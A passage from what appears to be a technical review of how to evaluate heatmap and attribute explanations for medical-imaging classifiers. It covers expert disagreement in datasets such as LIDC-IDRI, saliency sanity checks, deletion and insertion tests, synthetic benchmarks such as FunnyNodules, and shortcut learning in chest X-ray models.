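| 5 to 0 | 162 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 345 | 0.98 | 0.72 |

Gemini 3 appears nearly as good as a radiologist at recognizing tubes and pacemakers on images where the panel disagreed, but it trails by 26 percentage points on images where the panel was unanimous. Radiologists and models tend to get similarly mediocre scores on disputed images, so a test set full of them can make a weak model seem as good as an expert.

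If three out of five experts say a finding is present in an image, another expert with similar training should agree with the majority about 60 percent of the time. The chance that such an expert matches the majority on at least 80 of 100 images with the same split is less than 1 in 50,000.

A model can do somewhat better than a single expert by always choosing the more likely answer, but its agreement with a panel is still limited. If each expert has a 60 percent chance of saying "present", a panel of five will have a majority for "present" only 68 percent of the time. Even a model with the exact odds would therefore match the panel on no more than 68 percent of these images. The same applies to judging whether a nodule is spiculated or whether a pixel belongs inside the outline.

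### Attributes of lung nodules

Developers often use LIDC-IDRI to train and test attribute-based explanations because its radiologists rated each nodule of 3 millimetres or more on features such as margin, lobulation (a wavy outline) and spiculation. Most ratings run from 1 to 5. *Measuring Interobserver Disagreement* compares the ratings of 1,880 nodules, using an index that is 0 when radiologists give identical ratings.

 

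The disagreement index in *Measuring Interobserver Disagreement in Rating Diagnostic Characteristics of Pulmonary Nodule* was highest for subtlety (0.234), margin (0.223) and sphericity (0.217), lower for lobulation (0.194) and spiculation (0.162), and almost zero for internal structure (0.005). The last figure is probably so low because nodules rarely contain anything but soft tissue and the index does not correct for chance agreement.

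Merging the five rating levels into two reduced disagreement to 0.092 for spiculation and 0.117 for lobulation. For margin, counting the middle rating as "poorly defined" raised disagreement to 0.277, while counting it as "sharp" lowered it to 0.169. A developer can therefore make experts appear more or less consistent by changing how the ratings are grouped.

Agreement on attributes varies just as much elsewhere. *Semantic CT features and differentiation model*, a study of lung cancers and metastases, reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89 for cavitation (a hollow inside the lesion), 0.51 for spiculation and 0.27 for lobulation. Because agreement on lobulation is so low, a mismatch between a model's lobulation score and one radiologist's rating is weak evidence that the model is wrong.

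These comparisons leave out a more basic disagreement about which spots are nodules. The LIDC radiologists first read each scan alone, then saw the others' anonymous marks and could revise their own. *The Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC)* reports an early evaluation in which all four radiologists marked 24 of 71 lesions as nodules of at least 3 millimetres in the first round and 27 of 59 in the second. Even after the second round, 29 of the 59 had that mark from fewer than three radiologists.

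Researchers who train classifiers on LIDC-IDRI usually keep only nodules that at least three radiologists marked. In that early sample, the rule would remove about half of the lesions, the ones whose existence the experts disputed. Researchers then combine the malignancy ratings, which also run from 1 to 5, and drop every nodule whose combined rating is 3, or "indeterminate". Baltatzis, Bintsi and colleagues (2021) found in *The Pitfalls of Sample Selection* that the number of cases ranged from 664 to 4,252 across seven papers using this dataset.

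The rule for combining ratings also affects which nodules are kept and how they are labelled. A nodule rated 3, 3, 3 and 5 is excluded if the rule uses the median, which is 3, but kept and labelled malignant if it uses the mean, which is 3.5. Baltatzis and colleagues compared sets built with each rule. On the median set, a simple cut-off on nodule diameter classified 85.0 percent correctly and the best networks reached 90.9 percent. On the mean set, the cut-off reached 83.5 percent and the best network only 84.4 percent. The sets also differed in which scans they included, so the averaging rule may not explain the whole difference. Still, even if an explanation attributes a model's predictions on the mean set to spiculation, the model could have done nearly as well using size alone.

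### Why experts disagree

Some disagreement comes from vague definitions. The LIDC-IDRI scale for lobulation labels only its two ends, "marked" and "none", so each radiologist has to decide what a 3 looks like. Prakash and colleagues asked radiologists whether each finding had improved, worsened, stayed stable, appeared or resolved. They defined "stable" as no significant change, without saying how much change is significant. Two radiologists gave the same answer in 54.8 percent of 305 cases, for a kappa of 0.339. In 78 percent of the disagreements, one said "stable" and the other saw a change. They reported changes in opposite directions in only 11 cases. Clearer definitions should reduce this kind of disagreement and should take little effort to write.

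Uncertain boundaries are harder to fix. Consolidation, unlike the heart, often has no clear edge on an X-ray. It fades gradually into normal lung, so instructions can't specify exactly where a radiologist should draw the boundary. For findings like this, a lower pass mark or a comparison with a second radiologist makes more sense than asking for more careful drawing.

Experts can also have different valid reasons for the same diagnosis. One radiologist may mark the visible lung edge as the evidence for a pneumothorax, while another marks the dark space beyond it. Both are valid, even though the marked regions barely overlap. Written reasons can also differ. The senior radiologist who reviewed the disagreements for Fytas and colleagues found that, without the patient's history, one reader might choose the broad term "lung opacity" and another the more specific "consolidation". Some readers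 described what they saw, while others inferred a diagnosis from it.

Researchers can't tell from a low IoU or kappa which of these causes produced it. To find out, they would need to ask experts who agree on the diagnosis to list every sign they would accept as evidence, not just the one they marked.

### Combining several experts

The usual remedy for disagreement is a majority vote, which requires several readings of each example. CheXTemporal's radiologists estimated that one finding on one pair of X-rays takes 1 to 2 minutes. The dataset has 1,497 such examples, so one reading of each takes about 25 to 50 hours and three readings take 75 to 150. After the vote, a 3 to 2 split looks the same as a unanimous answer. If three radiologists each mark a different valid sign on an image, no pixel gets two votes and the majority region is empty.

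Adjudication needs two readers for every image and a third, usually senior, only where they disagree. Frequent disagreement reduces the time this saves. At the 45 percent rate of disagreement about change in CheXTemporal, the total would still be about 60 to 120 hours. Elangovan and colleagues argue that the adjudicator's answer is one more opinion, since a different adjudicator might have decided otherwise.

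Fytas and colleagues used the Cambridge data to test whether automatic rules could reproduce the senior radiologist's decisions. For atelectasis, a rule that accepts a finding if either reader reported it had a kappa of about 0.90 with those decisions, whereas a rule that requires both readers to report it had a kappa of 0.21. When the readers disagreed about atelectasis, the senior radiologist nearly always sided with the reader who reported it. That may be correct, if radiologists miss atelectasis more often than they report it wrongly, but it may also be one person's habit, and we can't tell which from the final labels.

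Statistical methods such as Dawid–Skene estimate how reliable each reader is and weight the answers accordingly. They need no extra expert time, but with two readers Dawid–Skene reached a kappa of only 0.23 for atelectasis. It would be hard to use on LIDC-IDRI because the dataset doesn't record which radiologist gave which rating.

Researchers can also drop disputed images, though this wastes the time experts spent on them. Wei and colleagues started with 1,000 X-rays, kept the 381 for which at least two of the three radiologists had accepted the whole list of findings, and chose 200 of these for the benchmark. This rule also removed images on which all three radiologists agreed that the list was wrong. It probably excluded many of the hardest cases, even though Wei and colleagues describe difficult cases as valuable for exposing a model's limits.

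When experts disagree, a dataset can keep all their answers instead of only the majority label. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, argue for a modest version of this, in which datasets keep "uncertain" as a label instead of forcing it into yes or no. With several readers, a test can also compare the model with the spread of their answers. If three of five radiologists call a nodule spiculated, the target is 0.6. Under a squared-error score, a model that answers 0.6 has no penalty and one that answers 0.95 has a penalty of 0.12. Against the majority label of 1, the penalties would be 0.16 and 0.0025, which favors the overconfident model.

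This method needs several readings of every image, and five readers give only a rough estimate of the true share. It also treats careless mistakes as considered opinions. Elangovan and colleagues doubt that it can separate good models from poor ones on images with high disagreement, and recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement. That seems the best default wherever several readings exist, because it requires no more expert time and shows how much of a score comes from images on which experts disagree.

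When experts mark different regions for valid reasons, a heatmap needs a different kind of score. Suppose three radiologists mark three separate signs of equal size, and a heatmap covers one of them perfectly. Its F1 score is 0.33 against the average of the three markings, but 1 against the closest single marking, which is a fairer score. However, each added radiologist makes a close match easier, so a radiologist's markings should be scored the same way, against the same number of colleagues, for comparison.

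## What can be tested without an expert?

A program can estimate an explanation's faithfulness and stability without an expert, because both concern only the model and its explanation. How well a heatmap overlaps an expert's outline, however, depends on which expert drew it. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025) separates such "machine-side" measures as faithfulness and stability from plausibility, which still needs human judgments. The paper uses tabular data instead of images, but it shows that a model's confidence doesn't guarantee a good explanation. On a task of telling sleep from waking, the predictions in which the model was most confident tended to have the worse explanations (AUROC 0.24).

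Researchers can test explanations without experts in three main ways. They can change the model and see how the heatmap changes, hide parts of the image and see how the prediction changes, or create artificial images for which they set the right answer.

### Scrambling and retraining the model

A program that traces every edge in an X-ray would highlight the ribs, the heart and the edge of a collapsed lung, and its output could easily be mistaken for a heatmap. But the output would be the same for every classifier, because the program doesn't use the classifier at all.

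*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests of whether a heatmap depends on what the network learned. In the weight randomisation test, researchers replace the network's learned weights with random numbers and compute the heatmap again. A method fails if the heatmap hardly changes, because the random weights contain nothing the network learned about disease. In the label randomisation test, researchers scramble the diagnoses in the training data, train a new network on them and check that its heatmaps differ from the original ones. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that people who judge heatmaps by eye may prefer methods that fail these tests.

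Grad-CAM passes this test on the toy network from the first section. The network's weights for pneumothorax were 0.8 and −0.4, and its heatmap had a red patch at the upper left. If someone swaps the two weights, the Grad-CAM weights become −0.1 and 0.2. The upper left cell falls to −0.1 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = −1.0, which ReLU sets to zero, and the lower right cell rises to −0.1 × 0 + 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. The patch therefore moves to the opposite corner, whereas the edge tracer's output would not change.

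Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, ran the weight test on eight heatmap methods, using networks that detect pneumothorax or pneumonia in chest X-rays. Most of the methods start from the gradient of the score with respect to each pixel and then smooth, accumulate or filter it. XRAI adds up these gradients over whole regions. The team scrambled an InceptionV3 network one layer at a time, from the output back to the input, and compared each new heatmap with the original using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and 0 for images with nothing in common. They also compared the trained network's heatmaps for 50 random pairs of X-rays. A method passed if its heatmaps after scrambling were no more similar to the originals than the heatmaps of two unrelated X-rays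 were to each other.

The study also tested whether heatmaps stay similar across separately trained models. It compared heatmaps from two models of the same design trained from different starting weights, then compared heatmaps from InceptionV3 and DenseNet121. A method passed each test if the structural similarity index (SSIM) between the heatmaps was above 0.5.

| Method | Pneumothorax: scrambled | Retrained | New design | Pneumonia: scrambled | Retrained | New design |
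|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | fail | fail | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| SmoothGrad | fail | fail | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| Integrated gradients | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | fail | fail | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| Grad-CAM | pass | fail | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| XRAI | fail | pass | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Guided backpropagation | pass | fail | fail | pass | pass | fail |
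| Guided Grad-CAM | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass | pass |

A fourth criterion, which did need expert markings, was whether the heatmap located the disease better than the average of all expert markings in the training and validation images. Only XRAI met this criterion. Every method therefore failed at least one criterion on each dataset.

XRAI also had the most repeatable heatmaps, with an SSIM of 0.643 between the two pneumothorax networks and 0.836 between the two pneumonia networks. But it failed the scrambling test on both datasets, and a method that barely depends on a network's weights will give similar heatmaps for any two networks. Repeatability is therefore worth reporting only for methods that have passed the scrambling test.

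The pass marks for retraining are also open to question. Arun and colleagues chose 0.5 because it is the midpoint of the scale. Their stricter standard came from networks trained directly to outline the disease, two of which reached an SSIM of 0.976 on pneumothorax. That figure may have little bearing on heatmaps. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) used pneumothorax images in which the experts' outlines cover only 1.4 percent of the picture on average. Two outlining networks that both leave nearly all of an image blank will have a high SSIM even if they disagree about the small part they mark, whereas most heatmaps give every pixel a value.

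The similarity measure may also matter. In a shorter preprint from the same year, *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging*, the team used rank correlation and overlap with experts' boxes instead of SSIM. On pneumonia X-rays, the gradient and smoothed integrated gradients hardly degraded when the team scrambled the weights, although both methods passed in the longer study. Grad-CAM did well in both studies. It was also the most sensitive when the team randomly flipped training labels and retrained the network.

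The amount a heatmap changes is a poor basis for ranking methods, for two reasons given in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022). Noise in a heatmap lowers its similarity to any other heatmap, so a noisy method seems more sensitive than a clean one. A partly scrambled network can also keep some of its old behaviour, because many designs have connections that skip layers, and a faithful heatmap should then keep some of its old content. The paper recommends using the test only to decide whether scrambling has an effect. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), a failure may show only that the network's structure produces convincing-looking maps for that method and task, not that the method ignores weights in general.

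The test is easy to pass, particularly for Grad-CAM. In networks with the simple ending described in the first section, Grad-CAM multiplies the feature maps by the same weights that the test scrambles, so the heatmap is almost certain to change. When Chapagai and colleagues scrambled only the final layer of their DenseNet, the average correlation between old and new heatmaps dropped to 0.030. Their vision transformer passed too. They then checked whether the heatmaps could help identify false alarms. Of the findings that the DenseNet reported on test images from its training hospital, 63.6 percent were false alarms according to the hospital's labels. Among the half whose heatmaps concentrated most on the chest, the share was 64.8 percent, slightly worse than with no selection. The model's margin (how far its score lay above the cut-off) separated true findings from false ones modestly (AUROC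 0.646). Chapagai and colleagues explain that a confident false alarm comes from strong apparent evidence, which lies in the chest just as it does for a real finding.

Later studies confirm that retraining can change heatmaps a great deal. Sigut and colleagues trained each of their glaucoma networks on five splits of the data. The median correlations between heatmaps from different splits were generally between 0 and 0.25 for VGG19 and InceptionV3, and higher for ResNet50 and Xception. *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics* reports that the IoU with experts' regions on CheXpert varied substantially over five runs that differed only in their random starting weights.

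An average over hundreds of images can stay the same even if every heatmap changes. Cedro and Chlebus trained 11 models three times each, and the average localisation scores barely changed between runs. For a ResNet-18 on X-rays of COVID-19 patients, the share of Grad-CAM's top-ranked pixels that fell inside the expert's region was 0.258, with a standard deviation of 0.01 between runs. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) relies on this stability. It notes that individual heatmaps can vary with the random seed, but its measures, which compare how different models rank the regions of the image, remained stable. Heatmaps may therefore support a conclusion about a whole dataset, such as "this model relies on the image border", even when the map for one patient is unreliable.

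A retrained network may also rely on different evidence, in which case a faithful heatmap should change. Scrambling and retraining don't show whether a heatmap changed for this reason or for no good reason, so researchers have to test what the prediction depends on.

### Hiding parts of the image

If a heatmap highlights the regions that a model uses as evidence, hiding them should quickly lower the model's confidence. A deletion test divides the image into patches, hides them in order from highest to lowest heatmap score and records the confidence after each step. An insertion test starts with an empty image and restores the patches in the same order, so a good heatmap makes the confidence rise quickly.

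Researchers usually summarise each test by the area under the confidence curve (AUCC). With $p_0$ for the confidence at the start and $p_k$ for the confidence after step $k$ of $n$ equal steps,

$$\mathrm{AUCC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{p_{k-1}+p_k}{2}.$$

This is the average height of the curve. Lower is better for deletion and higher is better for insertion. Suppose the X-ray with an 82 percent probability of pneumothorax goes through a deletion test in five steps, once in the order of the heatmap and once in random order:

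| Share of the image hidden | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, heatmap order | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Confidence, random order | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.10 |

For the heatmap, the averages of neighbouring values are 0.61, 0.295, 0.145, 0.10 and 0.10. They add up to 1.25, and dividing by 5 gives an AUCC of 0.25. The random order gives 0.50. This comparison is essential because the AUCC also depends on the model's initial confidence and its output for an empty image.

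A deletion test, unlike a comparison with expert outlines, gives a good score to a heatmap that correctly exposes a shortcut, such as the chest drain.

Much depends on what "hiding" means. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen tested seven heatmap methods on breast MRI. Their dataset had 1,022 scans of single breasts with the labels "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant", and they kept 116 for testing. The classifier was a slice transformer of the kind that Müller-Franzes and colleagues designed. It got 57 percent of the test scans right. They hid patches in steps of 5 percent, in four ways:

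- Black masking replaced the patch with a value ten standard deviations below the mean, darker than anything in the test scans.
- White masking used a value ten standard deviations above the mean, brighter than anything in the test scans.
- Minimum-intensity masking used the darkest value that occurs in the same scan.
- Attention masking left the pixels alone and blocked the patch inside the transformer, so that it no longer contributed to the computation.

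The table shows deletion AUCC for the methods that produce a separate heatmap for each diagnosis. Lower values are better.

| Method | Black | White | Minimum intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
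| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.369 | 0.376 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black masking, Grad-CAM scores hardly better than a random order, at 0.347 against 0.355 (lower is better). With attention masking, the same heatmaps from the same model score 0.336, against 0.512 for a random order. HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM that does not average gradients, is slightly worse than a random order in one column and clearly better in another.

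The likely cause is that the altered images are unlike the training data. The network was trained on complete scans, which had no patches ten standard deviations darker than average. The network may respond strongly to the extremely sharp borders of such a patch, and training did nothing to make its output sensible on such images. Its confidence can fall even if the patch hides only the empty background beside the breast. The test then measures the network's response to an unfamiliar image, which is much the same whichever patches are hidden first.

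The scores with black masking support this. A model that ignored the scan and always returned the same three probabilities would average one third over the three classes, because the probabilities add to 1. All the scores in the black column lie between 0.346 and 0.358. The model's confidence probably fell close to one third soon after masking began, which left little room for a good heatmap to score differently from a bad one.

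How patches are hidden clearly affects whether the test can distinguish a heatmap from a random order at all. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that it also strongly affects the ranking of methods, but the evidence for this is weaker. Gradient Attention Rollout ranks first with black masking, Grad-CAM ranks first with white or minimum-intensity masking, and the two tie with attention masking. However, their confidence intervals overlap in every column, so these changes may be noise. The middle of the ranking is also uncertain because a second table in the paper gives GMAR's score with attention masking as 0.445 instead of 0.412. The lower figure and its interval are identical to Grad-SAM's, which suggests a copying error.

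The other tests gave similar results. In the insertion test with attention masking, Grad-CAM scored 0.637 and Gradient Attention Rollout 0.621, compared with 0.505 for a random order. When Poolpol and colleagues counted only the first 30 percent of the deletion steps, Gradient Attention Rollout did slightly better.

Attention masking seems the best of the four, since it removes a patch without putting anything strange in its place. But it works only for transformers, and a scan with half its patches missing is still unusual for the model. For a convolutional network, filling patches with the minimum intensity may be a workable substitute, since Grad-CAM beat the random order by 0.153 in that column, nearly as much as the 0.176 with attention masking. Dark patches look natural on a breast MRI, where air is dark, but they may look less natural elsewhere.

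Another remedy is to hide the highest-ranked pixels in all the training images and train a new model on the result, so that hidden pixels are no longer unusual inputs. Singh, Barsky and colleagues (2026) object in *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* that this takes a lot of computation and gives one score for a whole dataset, so it can't be used to judge a single explanation. The new model also differs from the one that needed explaining.

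#### One heatmap per diagnosis, or one for all

Two of the seven methods in the breast MRI study, last-layer attention and Attention Rollout, use only the transformer's attention weights. They give a single heatmap for each scan, whatever the diagnosis. The other five use gradients and give a different heatmap for each diagnosis.

A deletion test tracks the model's confidence in one diagnosis. If a breast scan shows a harmless cyst and a suspicious mass, a heatmap for "malignant" can rank the mass first. A single heatmap for the whole scan may rank the cyst first, because the model used it as evidence for "benign". Hiding the cyst could then raise the confidence in "malignant", and the heatmap would lose points even though it correctly showed a region the model used.

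To compare the methods fairly, Poolpol and colleagues averaged the gradient-based heatmaps over the three diagnoses, counting evidence for and against each one. The deletion scores, with attention masking, changed as follows:

| Method | Heatmap for one diagnosis | Heatmap for all diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.412 | 0.403 |
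| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.421 |
| Last-layer attention | none | 0.407 |
| Attention Rollout | none | 0.413 |
| Random order | 0.512 | 0.512 |

Grad-CAM scores 0.336 and last-layer attention 0.407, where lower means more faithful, but Grad-CAM's lead should not be credited entirely to showing more accurately which parts of the image the model uses. When its heatmaps are averaged to remove the information about the diagnosis, Grad-CAM scores 0.475, which is worse than last-layer attention. Averaging may itself damage the heatmaps, and Poolpol and colleagues don't claim that it is the best way to combine them.

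#### What the order of patches leaves out

Deletion and insertion tests use only the order in which a heatmap ranks the patches. Squaring every value in a heatmap shrinks a broad red area to a small spot but doesn't change the order, so the AUCC stays the same. In an example from Singh and colleagues that uses artificial pictures of digits, a tight heatmap and one that covers irrelevant areas have nearly identical scores, though a clinician would find the tight one much more informative.

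The deletion test assumes there is only one piece of evidence. Suppose a classifier reports pneumothorax whenever it detects either the lung edge or a chest drain. A heatmap that highlights only the lung edge shows a real reason for the prediction, but hiding the edge leaves the drain visible, so the classifier's confidence stays high and the heatmap gets a poor score. The insertion test gives this heatmap a better score, because the lung edge alone is enough to restore the confidence. This is a good reason to report both tests.

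Singh and colleagues propose a replacement score that rewards a heatmap when the marked pixels are enough for the prediction and the unmarked ones are not. It then subtracts the share of the image marked. This penalty for size is sensible, but the score depends on a threshold, and they suggest choosing whichever threshold gives the highest score. They also train their own explanation method to maximise an approximation of the score, so the method's success on it is weak evidence of quality.

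Some researchers now report several of these tests together. *CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction*, a study of brain tumours, reports deletion, insertion and weight randomisation results for all 47 test patients instead of a few chosen images. It describes the randomisation test as a minimum requirement and cautions that none of its measures show that the heatmaps identify clinically meaningful structures.

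### Artificial images with a known answer

Someone who writes a program to draw artificial images can know in advance which pixels a model ought to need, which nobody knows for a real scan. Gallée and colleagues designed FunnyNodules to produce such images. Their program draws a grey ellipse that loosely resembles a lung nodule and varies it in six attributes. Roundness, spiculation, edge sharpness, size and brightness each have a value from 1 to 5, while internal structure, a small textured area in the middle, is either present or absent. The program distorts the outline to add spikes and blurs the edge to soften it. Random rotation and background noise make each image slightly different.

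A fixed rule then turns the attributes into a "diagnosis" from 1 to 5. Some attributes simply raise or lower the score. Roundness has an effect that depends on internal structure:

| | Round (1 or 2) | Oval (4 or 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No internal structure | −2 | +2 |
| Internal structure | +2 | −2 |

A model can't learn this rule from roundness alone. If half the nodules have an internal structure, an oval shape has no effect on average. A concept bottleneck model whose last step only adds up weighted attributes could not represent the rule, however many images it was trained on.

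Gallée and colleagues trained five models: a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121, a concept bottleneck model and two prototype models, HierViT and Proto-Caps. To find out what the models had learned, they redrew the same nodule with one attribute changed, keeping everything else fixed, including the random noise, and recorded how the predicted diagnosis changed. They drew 100 images for each value of an attribute. This can't be done with patients, because a more spiculated real nodule usually differs in other ways too.

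The models mostly followed the simple rules, but every model handled roundness correctly only when the nodule had no internal structure. An ordinary accuracy figure can hide such a flaw, partly because Gallée and colleagues count a diagnosis as correct if it is at most one class away from the truth. If the five classes were equally common, a model that always predicted class 3 would score 60 percent.

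#### Testing heatmaps and similar cases for each attribute

The program also produces a mask for each attribute as it draws. The mask for spiculation covers the spikes, the mask for internal structure covers the textured area, and the mask for edge sharpness is a ring around the border, narrow for a sharp edge and wide for a soft one. Researchers can use these masks to check whether a model's heatmap for "spiculation" falls on the spikes, which is rarely possible on real scans. Gallée and colleagues cite an earlier attempt to mark such regions automatically on real lung nodules, but it covered only two of eight attributes. They provide the masks but do not report how well any heatmap method matches them.

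Knowing how an image was produced does not fully determine which pixels a model needs, and some masks are more certain than others. Gallée and colleagues assume that the whole nodule is relevant to its size, but a network could measure size from the border alone. A faithful heatmap would then miss most of the mask.

The two prototype models, HierViT and Proto-Caps, explain each attribute by showing a training image that is supposed to share it. The team tested whether these images did, which is easy to check because the program records every attribute. HierViT's examples had the right brightness every time but the right edge sharpness only 88.0 percent of the time. Proto-Caps was weakest on size, where its examples were right 86.3 percent of the time.

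#### Training-set size and the Trust Index

Artificial images cost almost nothing, so Gallée and colleagues could repeat the training with 100, 500 and 1,800 images. They also proposed a single number, the Trust Index, to compare how well a model predicts diagnoses and attributes:

$$TI = P - \frac{A}{P}.$$

Here $P$ is the model's diagnostic accuracy and $A$ is its average accuracy on the attributes. A value near zero is considered ideal. A value far above zero is supposed to mean that the model diagnoses well without having learned the attributes. A value far below zero is supposed to mean that it has learned the attributes but not how to combine them.

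The formula doesn't measure this balance properly. If a model gets 80 percent of both diagnoses and attributes right, the index is 0.8 − 0.8/0.8 = −0.2, when a balanced model should get 0. The index is zero only when $A = P^2$, so equal accuracies give zero only if both are 100 percent. A model with 80 percent of diagnoses but only 64 percent of attributes correct would get a perfect index, even though more than a third of its stated reasons were wrong.

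Rearranging the formula as $A = P(P - TI)$ gives the attribute accuracy from the published figures, and the last column of the table comes from this calculation.

| Model | Diagnosis accuracy, 100 images | 500 images | 1,800 images | Trust Index, 100 images | Attribute accuracy, 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.828 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.225 | 0.87 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.824 | 1.0 | 0.998 | −0.242 | 0.88 |
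| HierViT | 0.848 | 0.982 | 0.997 | −0.240 | 0.92 |
| Proto-Caps | 0.744 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.299 | 0.78 |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.478 | 0.498 | 0.952 | −1.341 | 0.87 |

With 100 images, Proto-Caps has a worse index than ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and HierViT, even though its two accuracies, 0.78 and 0.74, are closer together than any other model's. Its index is worse mainly because of its lower diagnosis accuracy, since $P$ appears in the denominator. Reporting the two accuracies side by side would be clearer.

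Even a sound comparison of accuracies could not prove that the diagnosis depends on the attributes. The ResNet-50 predicts both side by side in its last layer, so it could get every attribute right and still base the diagnosis on something else. Redrawing a nodule with one attribute changed is a much better test of that dependence.

The accuracies show that the concept bottleneck model had difficulty getting from the attributes to the diagnosis. It predicted attributes about as well as the ResNet-50 after 100 images, but its diagnoses were poor even after 500 and became good only with 1,800. Gallée and colleagues did not tune the models extensively, so this may reflect the particular set-up more than a general weakness of concept bottleneck models.

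#### Why success may not carry over to patients

FunnyNodules omits most of what makes a lung scan hard to read. The nodules have no vessels or ribs around them, and their attributes have exact values, whereas radiologists often disagree about how lobulated a real nodule is. Six attributes fully determine the diagnosis, but in patients, two nodules that look the same may have different diagnoses. Real scans can also contain traces of the scanner or hospital that a model can use as shortcuts. The artificial images have no such traces, so a model that reasons correctly on them may still rely on shortcuts in real scans. Gallée and colleagues say that the dataset cannot replace evaluation on real data. A failed test is more informative than a passed one, because if an explanation method can't find large spikes on a plain background, developers have little reason to expect it to find small ones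 next to a blood vessel.

More realistic test images start from real scans. For *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification* (2023), researchers added artificial lesions to brain MRI slices. They smoothed random noise until it formed blobs, sorted the blobs into regular and irregular shapes, and placed three to five of one kind on each slice without overlap. They made the lesions whiter or fainter to vary the difficulty. A copy of the lesions on a black background serves as the exact answer for checking explanations. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) reuses this benchmark and reports that the slices come from 1,007 scans of healthy adults aged 22 to 37.

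The network has to tell regular lesions from irregular ones. All the lesions on a slice are of the same kind, so it needs to examine only one. If it examines only one, a faithful heatmap would highlight just that lesion, and the benchmark would count the others as missed because its ground truth marks every lesion.

The blobs also don't look much like disease. *Local Label-Informed Feature Transfer for Generating Ground-Truth Medical Images* (2026) uses generative models to add more realistic lesions to chosen areas of healthy brain scans. It leaves every pixel outside those areas unchanged, so any change in the classifier's prediction must come from the edited area. But real lesions often affect the tissue around them. A growing tumour can cause swelling and push neighbouring structures aside. A classifier for real patients may rely on those signs, which the generated images exclude.

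## Does a match with expert markings show what the model used?

The program that draws an artificial nodule records which pixels matter, but for a patient's scan developers have at best an expert's outline. Many use it anyway to judge explanations. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023; "XAI" means explainable AI) cites a review of 312 papers that proposed new explanation methods. Of the 181 with a quantitative evaluation, 68 measured plausibility, the most common of twelve criteria.

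Where a heatmap falls and what the model relies on are separate facts, so four combinations are possible:

| | The model relies on the lesion | The model relies on something else |
|---|---|---|
| **The heatmap falls on the lesion** | The heatmap looks right and is right. A glaucoma classifier uses the optic disc, and the heatmap marks the disc. | The heatmap looks right but misleads. A classifier recognises a brain tumour's type from the anatomy around it, but the heatmap marks the tumour. |
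| **The heatmap falls elsewhere** | The heatmap looks wrong and is wrong. A classifier detects tiny bulges in the retina's blood vessels, but a coarse heatmap marks the area beside them. | The heatmap looks wrong but can be faithful. A skin classifier relies on the dark corners of the photograph, and the heatmap marks the corners. |

*Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (2019) compares two skin classifiers with the same AUROC of 0.85. One wrongly called an image a harmless mole with 99.6 percent confidence, and two heatmap methods marked the dark corners of the picture. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) lists other shortcuts, including pen marks on skin and the patient's position in COVID-19 detection. Position affects the whole image, so a heatmap could hardly mark it.

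Developers can use an expert's outline to check whether the heatmap falls on the lesion. To learn whether the model relies on the lesion, they have to experiment on the model, for example by hiding the lesion. A heatmap may be unfaithful even when it correctly leaves out a lesion the model doesn't rely on. If the skin classifier relies on the corners of the image and the heatmap marks a stray hair, the heatmap doesn't show that the model relies on the corners.

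This matters most when developers choose a heatmap method by its overlap score. For the pneumothorax classifier that relies on the chest drain, a method that marks only the drain may not overlap the radiologist's outline of the lung edge at all, while the method that traces edges will overlap it somewhat. A developer who picks the edge-tracing method won't see that the classifier relies on the drain. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) calls this the pitfall of plausibility.

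In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) directly tested which parts of an image networks relied on. They trained networks on full chest X-rays to recognise five findings, then blanked out either the lungs or everything else. For all five findings, the networks did better without the lungs than with only the lungs. With only the lungs, their results for atelectasis, pleural effusion and pneumonia were close to chance or below it.

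Some of this is legitimate, since an enlarged heart lies between the lungs and an effusion collects at their edges. That explanation fits pneumonia less well. Sourget and colleagues trained and tested networks on X-rays with the whole lung area boxed out, and these networks still had an AUROC of at least 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model that used only birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam had an AUROC of 0.60. The glaucoma results were closer to what an ophthalmologist would hope for. Networks that saw only the optic disc reached 0.78, and networks with the disc boxed out reached 0.44, which is no better than guessing.

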